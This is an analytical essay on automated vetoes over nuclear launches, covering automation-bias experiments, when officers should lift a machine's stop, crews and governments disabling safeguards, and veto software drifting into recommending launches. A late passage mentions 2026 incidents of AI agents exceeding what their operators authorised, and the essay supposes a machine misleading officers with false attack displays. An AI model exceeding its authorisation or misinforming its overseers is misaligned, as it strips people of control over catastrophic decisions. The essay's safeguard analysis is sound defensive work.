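Since 2014 the US Air Force has equipped F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system. Its computer predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it up and returns control to the pilot a few seconds later.

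The designers of the collision-avoidance system gave it three rules, in order of priority: do no harm, do not get in the pilot's way, and prevent collisions. They put preventing collisions last because pilots would have turned the system off if they found it a nuisance. In tests, pilots flew towards the ground to find how late they were willing to pull up, and the engineers set the system to act later than that. A pilot can also override it in the air.

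By the early 2020s the Air Force credited the system with saving at least ten pilots. In 2016, for example, a student over Arizona passed out in a hard turn, and the system pulled his aircraft out of the dive that followed while his instructor shouted at him to recover.

The first lesson is that a nuclear veto should intervene rarely, and only when a competent officer would already have stopped. That would keep wrongful vetoes low and help operators trust the machine. But it would also not intervene when warnings are ambiguous and competent officers disagree, and those cases are a large part of the reason for wanting a veto.

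The F-16 system also has several advantages that a nuclear veto would lack. It deals with fixed terrain rather than an adversary who might try to deceive it, and engineers can test it in the air as often as they like. Pilots can tell at once when a pull-up was needless. Above all, the pilots it saved were unconscious, distracted or disoriented, so the system did what they would have wanted, whereas a nuclear veto would act against people who were awake and had decided to launch.

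### Accepting a machine's mistakes

The cases so far mostly concern people who resist a machine. The opposite danger is automation bias, or accepting a machine's output too readily. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment on both tendencies with 9,000 adults in nine countries.

Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using the shape of its wings and tail. In most of the ten rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and the person could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, and as extensively tested and trained or still being tested. They also decided at random whether the advice was right.

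People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to switch after its advice. Their predicted chance of switching was 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16% for those with the most. If this applies to officers, a short course on how a veto works might make them defer to it more than either no training or thorough training would. The differences are modest, though, and some of the advice was right, so switching was not always a mistake.

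Harder rounds made people about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch after AI advice, while people who did well in practice were slightly less likely to switch. Both findings suggest that a tired or uncertain officer would be more likely to defer to the machine.

Military training may make people less likely to follow wrong advice from an AI. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. When an AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, cadets had a predicted chance of about 8% of following it, compared with 18% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as skill in the practice rounds.

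The comparison between the public and the cadets is imperfect because the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI had become much more familiar. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little, since recognising aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology, but the cadets' greater exposure to AI tools could explain part of the result. The cadets also lacked the experience of serving officers and were in no danger during the test.

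Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45% of rounds, which they call algorithm aversion. That figure is less informative than it looks because it probably includes rounds in which the AI agreed with an answer that was already right, so the cadet had no reason to switch. Only about half of the advice was correct, so if the figure counted only real rejections, the cadets would have had to reject nearly nine-tenths of the correct advice.

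The cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser, AI or human, had been extensively tested. This is sensible if the description is accurate. But no test against real attacks could support such a description of a nuclear veto, so a confident briefing might persuade officers to trust the veto more than they should.

Neither experiment measured errors of omission, which may be the form of automation bias that matters most for a veto. People make an error of omission when they fail to act because the machine gave no alert, and an error of commission when they follow wrong advice. Accepting a wrongful veto would be an error of commission. Officers would make an error of omission if a bad warning reached them and they trusted it because the machine had not flagged it. When the adviser in the experiments stayed silent, people had no chance to revise their answer, so the researchers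 could not see whether silence made them careless.

Accurate machines may make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review of research on this bias, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. An officer who had seen an automatic veto work correctly in every exercise might check very little himself.

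Military accidents have involved both too much trust in automation and too little. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 in which established practice favoured automatic settings and the automated tracking and identification systems of American Patriot missiles contributed to three deaths. Kahn and colleagues cite the opposite error in 1988, when the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. By their account, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

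### When an officer should lift a stop

A soft stop leaves an officer to weigh the machine's objection against everything else he knows. How much weight it deserves depends mainly on how often the machine wrongly stops true warnings. Let *r* be the probability of a real attack, as the officer judges it before the machine objects. Let *c* be the share of false alarms that the machine catches, and *w* the share of true warnings that it wrongly stops. After the machine objects, the probability of a real attack is

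*rw* / (*rw* + (1 − *r*)*c*).

Suppose the officer is 99% sure of an attack and the machine catches 90% of false alarms. As before, assume a launch makes sense only if the attack is more than about 95% likely to be real.

| True warnings wrongly stopped | Probability of a real attack after the machine objects | What the officer should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 52% | Leave the stop in place |
| 5% | 85% | Leave the stop in place |
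| 20% | 96% | Lift it, though only just |
| 50% | 98% | Lift it |

If a machine wrongly stops half of all true warnings, a stop hardly changes the officer's estimate, so he would be right to ignore it, just as a doctor is right to ignore an alert that is usually irrelevant. But even a good machine may not change the decision of an officer who is sure enough. If he begins 99.9% sure that a warning is true, a stop from a machine that wrongly stops 5% of true warnings still leaves him about 98% sure, and he should lift the stop.

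In practice, neither the operator nor the engineers would know *w*. The operator would judge the machine by how it behaved in exercises and by what his superiors told him.

An officer would find it easier to decide whether to accept the system's objection if he could see the reasons for it. He can't check a message that reads only "Probability of attack 52%". If the message states that no radar has confirmed the satellite's report and lists the radars that should have, he can verify that with a phone call. At Three Mile Island, a display that explained why the pumps had started might have led the operators to suspect the valve. Seeing the reasons also helps an officer recognize when the objection is wrong, for example because he knows that one of the listed radars has just been destroyed.

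A detailed explanation may increase trust even when the machine is mistaken. Kahn and colleagues warn that some explanations make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. They cite evidence that designs work better when they lead people to verify the output themselves. For example, if there were time, a veto might require the officer to contact one sensor site before accepting or lifting the stop.

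### Delay, blame and the temptation to disable

Officers will also consider whether they could be punished. If a launch crew leaves a mistaken veto in place, it has failed to carry out an authenticated order from the president. If it overrides a correct one, the launch is a disaster, but the crew can say that it followed orders. A crew that expects to be punished for delay but not for overriding has a strong incentive to override.

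Operators also face some pressure not to override a stop. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are the same. Leaving a stop in place may feel like inaction, especially to someone who dreads firing a nuclear weapon, and many crew members might be relieved to have a reason to wait. A commander could strengthen this tendency by promising that nobody would be punished for leaving a stop in place while checking its stated reason. But an officer who wanted to disobey a valid order could then use the stop as an excuse.

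Crews are most likely to sabotage the system in quiet times. In a crisis, they would have only minutes to tamper with it, but they would work with it for years beforehand. If it kept interrupting exercises, communication tests and maintenance, they would learn to silence it, as hospital staff did with their forms. Minuteman crews once had the enabling code already in their launch centres, which suggests that convenience can defeat a nuclear safeguard too. Separate staff could look for workarounds by monitoring how often and how quickly crews lift the stop. An override entered two seconds after every alert probably means that nobody is reading the reasons.

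A hard stop would prevent hasty overrides more reliably because it would leave the crew no choice during the launch. It would also give crews and commanders a stronger motive to disable it beforehand, since they could not correct a mistaken block later. Whether a military organisation would then remove the veto permanently is a separate question from what one crew does on one shift.

### Exercises in place of experience

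Nuclear crews get almost no practice with real cases, which is their greatest difference from the other operators. Strom's blocking alert went off 194 times in six months, and controllers at a busy centre see conflict alerts routinely. Operators in both settings soon find out what happened, so they can learn which alerts to believe. No launch crew has ever received a real order to fire, so crews would have to learn about a veto almost entirely from exercises.

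Whoever writes the training exercises would decide how far crews trust the automatic veto. If every practice order is valid and the veto occasionally interrupts one, crews will learn to see it as an obstacle, whereas if the veto is always right, they will learn to defer to it. The exercises could include both correct and mistaken vetoes, but the right mix depends on how often real vetoes would be wrong, which nobody knows.

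Crews would gain experience with vetoes slowly. If a crew saw one practice veto a month for three years and every one was correct, the machine could still be wrong about 8% of the time.

Inexperience could make crews either more obedient or more sceptical. Stanislav Petrov distrusted the Soviet warning in 1983 partly because the system was new, and a crew facing its first real veto might distrust it for the same reason. But cadets who have never seen an adviser fail may believe a briefing that calls it well tested. Evidence from hospitals and air traffic control cannot show which reaction is more likely, because it comes from people who have seen the alerts many times.

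A military could learn more by testing launch crews and warning officers in simulators with different kinds of veto. It could vary how often the system was wrong, whether it displayed reasons and what the crew believed about the penalty for delay. Researchers could also measure errors of omission by having the system let a false warning through and recording whether the officers questioned it. However, the crews would usually know they were in a simulator and that nobody would die if they launched.

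## Whether a system built only to stop stays that way

A veto-only system cannot order a launch, but installing one could still make a launch more likely. The formulas at the start imply that requiring a machine's consent can never raise the chance of an unauthorised launch. That result assumes that installing the system doesn't change how leaders, officers and engineers behave, but it might.

### What leaders infer from silence

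An alarm becomes more believable when a check that usually catches false alarms does not veto it. Suppose an alarm has a 1% chance of being real, and the check catches 90% of false alarms and wrongly vetoes 5% of real ones. Out of 10,000 such alarms, 100 are real and 9,900 are false. The check lets through 95 of the real ones and 990 of the false ones, so 95 of the 1,085 alarms that pass, or about 8.8%, are real.

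A leader would be right to take an alarm that passes the check more seriously, but wrong to treat it as confirmed, because more than nine in ten such alarms are still false. The check removes nine-tenths of the false alarms, so accidental launches fall only if leaders become less than ten times as likely as before to act on each alarm that passes.

That margin looks wide in peacetime, when a leader who wants to be 95% sure will not launch at either 1% or 8.8%. It is narrower in a crisis, when an alarm may seem likely to be real before any machine examines it. The table shows how much the check's silence should raise the probability that an alarm is real, both for a check that works as described and for one that catches only half of false alarms.

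| Probability of a real attack before the check | After silence, if the check catches 90% of false alarms | After silence, if it catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 2% |
| 10% | 51% | 17% |
| 50% | 90% | 66% |
| 67% | 95% | 79% |

If a leader launches only when he is at least 95% sure an attack is real, he won't launch on any of 300 alarms that each seem two-thirds likely to be real. Suppose 200 of them are real and 100 are false, and a check that can veto a launch lets through 190 real alarms and ten false ones. He now launches on all 200, so accidental launches rise from none to ten, even though he has reasoned correctly and the check has worked as intended. He breaks even by his own standard because he also answers 190 real attacks, but a government that installed the check to prevent accidental launches would have more of them.

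If the check catches only half of false alarms, perhaps because it relies on the same sensors as everyone else, he launches on 50 false ones. Each time he launches, he believes the alarm is 95% likely to be real, but he is wrong in about one launch in five.

Software that filters warnings without vetoing them has the same effect. Agahi hopes that AI that rules out false missile tracks will let operators concentrate on credible threats. Operators may then treat whatever remains on the screen as credible simply because the software left it there.

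A designer could avoid any signal that looks like approval. The display might list the evidence the machine examined instead of showing a green light, and add that one in ten false alarms also passes the machine's check. It should show a separate message when the machine has too little data to judge, because otherwise a crashed machine looks the same as one that has found nothing wrong.

This would help, but a leader who knows about the machine can draw the inference without a green light. The "one in ten" figure would also come mostly from simulations, so it might be badly wrong. Officials could hide the check from the president, but he might still learn that the alarms reaching him had become rarer and more serious. They would also be hiding how his own warning system works.

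### Relaxing because a backup exists

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the facilities less secure. He also noted that leaders have a political incentive to be seen acting after a disaster. A government might install a veto for the same reason after a well-publicised false alarm, without asking how its officers would react.

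Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, summarises Sagan's three reasons why adding safeguards can make a system less safe. A single fault can disable several safeguards at once, as when checks that vote on a result share the same error. People also check less carefully when they know others are checking (shirking), and they take more risks when they feel safer (overcompensation). Norman's example of shirking is NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people had reviewed it, but it crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down. Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem, but one crash cannot show that fewer would have done better.

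Aviation provides a clearer case of a backup changing what people learn. A Boeing 747 has four engines and can fly fairly safely on one. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) reports that the industry thought the loss of all four so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. In June 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean, and they restarted only after the aircraft had lost height. Similarly, a military that believed its sensors, its officers and a veto would together stop every false alarm might teach crews that any alarm that got past all three was real.

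Governments can also become less cautious. Officials might shorten the warning conferences or keep more missiles ready to fire because the machine seemed to make this safe. Strategic Air Command relaxed the two-person rule in 1977 for a similar reason. It would be more serious if a country that had always planned to wait for the first detonations adopted launch on warning. Because that country would not previously have launched on a false alarm, the switch could only add to the risk, even with a very good veto.

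No one knows how strong these effects are. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed how much Sagan's result depends on his assumptions. In Sagan's numerical example, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off the effectiveness of every guard, so a force of six is useless. Bunn instead supposed that each extra guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level. The force then does better than Sagan's ever does and never collapses. With a reduction of 5%, it becomes almost 100% effective and stays there.

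Bunn also thinks that extra guards may make each one more effective, because guards who feel hopelessly outgunned are likely to run. A veto could likewise encourage a watch officer who doubts a warning but does not want to be the only one to say so.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's ideas in a computer simulation. Adding guards made the simulated facility less secure when it also gave terrorists more chances to infiltrate the guard force, and shirking made this worse. Overcompensation alone did not cause added guards to reduce security, but it made the facility more vulnerable to infiltration. The simulation assumes the strength of each effect instead of measuring it, so it provides little evidence of how large the danger is in a warning centre. The results suggest that careless officers matter most when whatever causes the machine's error would also mislead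 them.

Small changes in behaviour can have a large combined effect because they multiply. For example, officers might let through four times as many false alarms as before, and leaders might become three times as likely to act on the ones that reach them. If the veto still catches 90% of what the officers miss, accidental launches become 4 × 3 × 0.1 = 1.2 times as common as they were without the veto. Either change alone would have left them less than half as common.

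One remedy is to bar officials from taking the veto into account when they set other safeguards. They would have to justify the conferences, the two-person rule and the number of missiles on alert as if the machine did not exist. Watch officers could also record their own judgement of a warning before seeing the machine's output.

Such a rule protects procedures better than attention, because an officer can follow every step and still look less carefully. Commanders could test for this by feeding false warnings into the live system, but that risks a repeat of the 1979 training-tape alarm. Simulators are safer, but Bunn expects people to shirk less in tests because they know they are being tested.

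### Switching the veto off in a crisis

Norman adds a fourth problem to Sagan's three. If a safeguard gets in the way of the work, the most dedicated workers will defeat it, for example by propping a locked door open with a waste basket. Launch crews might quietly defeat a veto system in the same way, or a government could openly write into its war plans that the veto is switched off when its forces go on alert.

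The best evidence on how leaders might treat a suspect command system comes from the wargames mentioned earlier. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran them with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up a revolt in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, it invaded and was considering a nuclear strike. The researchers told some randomly chosen teams that a cyber attack by the neighbour could probably cut off their ability to launch, and that nobody knew how to fix the weakness.

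Those teams did not rush to fire before they lost the ability. No team used nuclear weapons unless it had a cyber weapon of its own, and many players with only the weakness said it had made them more restrained. But many teams planned to protect their deterrent by giving launch authority to lower-ranking commanders or to machines. One wrote that it would "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces". Another wanted to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could retaliate automatically after a nuclear attack or if the country lost the war.

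A binding veto that an enemy might trigger would give leaders a similar weakness to worry about. Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the weakness in their game extreme, and they say it would be unlikely in reality unless a state had a highly centralised command system with few backups. A hard stop that covered every weapon would come close to such a system. Leaders who reacted as the players in the game did would switch off the veto and might install an automated launch system in its place.

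One team's especially worrying plan told lower-ranking commanders to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system. Under that order, a veto that froze by mistake could look like a successful cyber attack and cause the launch it was supposed to prevent.

The games also suggest how often a veto that switches off when forces go on alert would be missing when leaders needed it. Teams put their nuclear forces on alert in 33% of games in the first scenario and 81% in the second. They used nuclear weapons in none of the games in the first scenario and 9% in the second. The veto would therefore have been off in about four-fifths of games in the second, more dangerous scenario, though most of the teams that went on alert never meant to fire.

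The players faced no live opponent and knew the crisis was fictional, so these percentages are a poor guide to what a real cabinet would do. Losing trust in digital systems doesn't always lead to automation. One player said the weakness had encouraged a return to analogue command. A government that did this would lose its software veto, but people would still control the launch.

A designer could discourage leaders from switching the veto off by requiring two officials from outside the launch chain to agree and imposing a wait before the shutdown takes effect. But if leaders cannot switch the veto off quickly, it becomes a block they cannot override for the length of the crisis, which affects deterrence. Leaders who can switch it off quickly probably will as soon as they fear sabotage. A veto that delays launch only very briefly gives them less reason to switch it off, but it also gives less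 protection.

### From objecting to recommending

Software that decides whether to object to a launch probably calculates how likely the attack is to be real. If it objects whenever that probability is below 95%, engineers could easily make it display "99%" when it has no objection. A later version could list the president's options beside that number, and another could put a launch first on the list. Each change looks like a modest improvement, but the final version recommends a launch.

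Armed forces already use AI to help plan operations. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, War on the Rocks, 2026) reports that the Pentagon used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for Iran. If an official wanted the veto software to give advice too, engineers and commanders would therefore already be used to such tools.

Competition between states adds to the pressure to extend a veto system to launching weapons. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), interviews and a table-top exercise pointed to a "race to the bottom", in which competition spreads AI tools through nuclear forces. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, likewise thinks that one state's use of AI might push others to match it. In the surveys by Schwartz and Horowitz,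 the public found an automated threat more believable, which gives governments a motive to automate the launch itself. Such an extension is therefore plausible, but nobody has observed one, because no state is known to have an automated veto.

The machine can also gain influence without any change to its software if officials remove a person who used to have to agree to a launch. In the earlier two-person example, each crew member had a 1% chance of acting without a valid order, so the chance that both would was 0.01%. Suppose officials replace the second person with a machine check that lets through 10% of unauthorised orders. The chance of an unauthorised launch rises to 0.1%, ten times what it was. One person can now launch unless the machine blocks it, even though the machine still cannot start a launch itself.

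Saltini thinks AI is most useful in narrow functions that include backups and human oversight. For a veto, this could mean software that outputs only "objection" or "no objection" and then discards its calculation. Software with any added output would count as a new system and need new approval, and a separate rule would forbid using "no objection" in place of a person's vote.

Officers need to see a system's reasons before lifting a stop, and those reasons are most of what an adviser would provide. Software is also easy to copy, so officials could leave the approved veto untouched and run the same model separately to recommend responses, much as the Soviet Union built Perimeter alongside its code locks.

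### Limits in the wiring and limits in the instructions

A designer can prevent a machine from starting a launch by leaving out the connection it would need. For example, the only wire out of the veto computer might lead to a switch that interrupts the order on its way to the crew. Even a faulty or hijacked computer could do no more through that wire than block a good order or let a bad one pass. Strong links and permissive action links have physical limits of this kind.

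The alternative is to connect an AI to the network that carries launch orders and instruct it never to send one. This is cheaper and more flexible, but it works only if the AI follows the instruction and nobody changes it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which their AI agents did more than their operators had authorised.

Even the physical version needs some care. Like a timed hold, the switch must act before the crew turn their keys, or lifting the stop would fire the missile. The computer also needs sensor data, software updates and a link to any outside authority that can lift the stop. Each connection gives an intruder a way in, and a technician who adds another for convenience may leave only the computer's instructions, rather than its wiring, to prevent it from starting a launch.

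A machine can also make a launch more likely by misinforming people. If it can display anything on a warning officer's screen, it could show a false attack without sending any order. Downer reports that Sagan's 1993 research found that false indications from safety devices and backup systems in the American missile-warning network had nearly triggered nuclear war. How close they came is debatable, but those devices, like a system built only to stop, had no power to launch weapons.

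The designer could restrict the machine to a fixed list of messages, such as "no radar has confirmed this report", so that it could never announce an attack. It would then have no message to explain an objection nobody had foreseen, and such objections may be the reason a government would want a learning system instead of a fixed rule.

Keeping nuclear networks separate from conventional forces also costs money. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider (2026) compares ways of building a nuclear network. A separate network with many small parts and many routes between them resists cyber attack best, but it is also the least efficient and most expensive. She expects the highest chance of accidental nuclear use if the same kind of network shares parts with conventional forces. Budget officials will still be tempted to share parts to save money.

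She also thinks a network with a few large hubs gives an enemy more reason to attack. A single veto computer that every order passed through would be such a hub. Separate computers in each launch centre would be less tempting targets, but engineers would have to wire many more machines correctly and keep them that way.

Adding a second computer to supervise the first only moves the problem to the second. Downer explains that a device managing backups must be at least as reliable as the most critical system it serves, and that engineers cannot keep adding backups for such devices forever. He quotes a report to American aviation regulators which concluded that some core mechanisms "just have to work correctly".

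### What an independent review would have to inspect

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic check of a country's protections against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use of its nuclear systems. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for new reviews in every country with nuclear weapons, to take account of AI. Earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central and that engineers can test the technology adequately, but all three assumptions may fail with AI.

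The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* project starts from a similar concern. It says the American policy of requiring positive human actions is necessary but insufficient, and it plans to list specific safeguards. Its organisers will test these in table-top exercises for the United States, then ask experts on other nuclear powers whether the safeguards would work in those countries.

Reviewers of a veto system could begin with the hardware, because they can inspect it without understanding the model inside. They would trace every connection into and out of the machine, including maintenance ports and update links, and try to make it do something other than interrupt an order. They would also compare every message it can display with the list that officials originally approved.

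Reviewers should give the war plans and standing orders the same attention. They should find out who can switch the veto off, at what alert level, how quickly, and how often people have done so in exercises. They should also look for any order that treats a frozen command system as an enemy attack. Staffing and alert records from before and after the system was installed would show whether officials had dropped a human check, shortened a conference or put more missiles on alert.

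Measuring how people respond when the machine doesn't block a launch is harder. Reviewers could run the same simulated alarms with similar groups of officers and leaders, with the veto in place for only some groups. They would record how many more false alarms officers let through when the veto was in place, and how much readier leaders were to act on an alarm the machine had passed. They could then multiply the two increases and compare the result with the veto's catch rate to estimate roughly whether the veto prevents more accidental launches than it causes. If it doesn't, the reviewers need the authority to recommend removing it.

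Bunn's advice on guards applies to these exercises. He wants independent teams to design a guard force's exercises, because the force is unlikely to take seriously the idea that its own members shirk. The reviewers would also need to understand both advanced AI and nuclear operations. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that the people who build the most advanced AI models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI.

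A review every few years would miss a change that engineers made a month after the review. Reviewers could require a new inspection after every software update, but this would be slow and expensive. They could instead forbid updates between reviews, but known faults would then stay in the veto until the next review.
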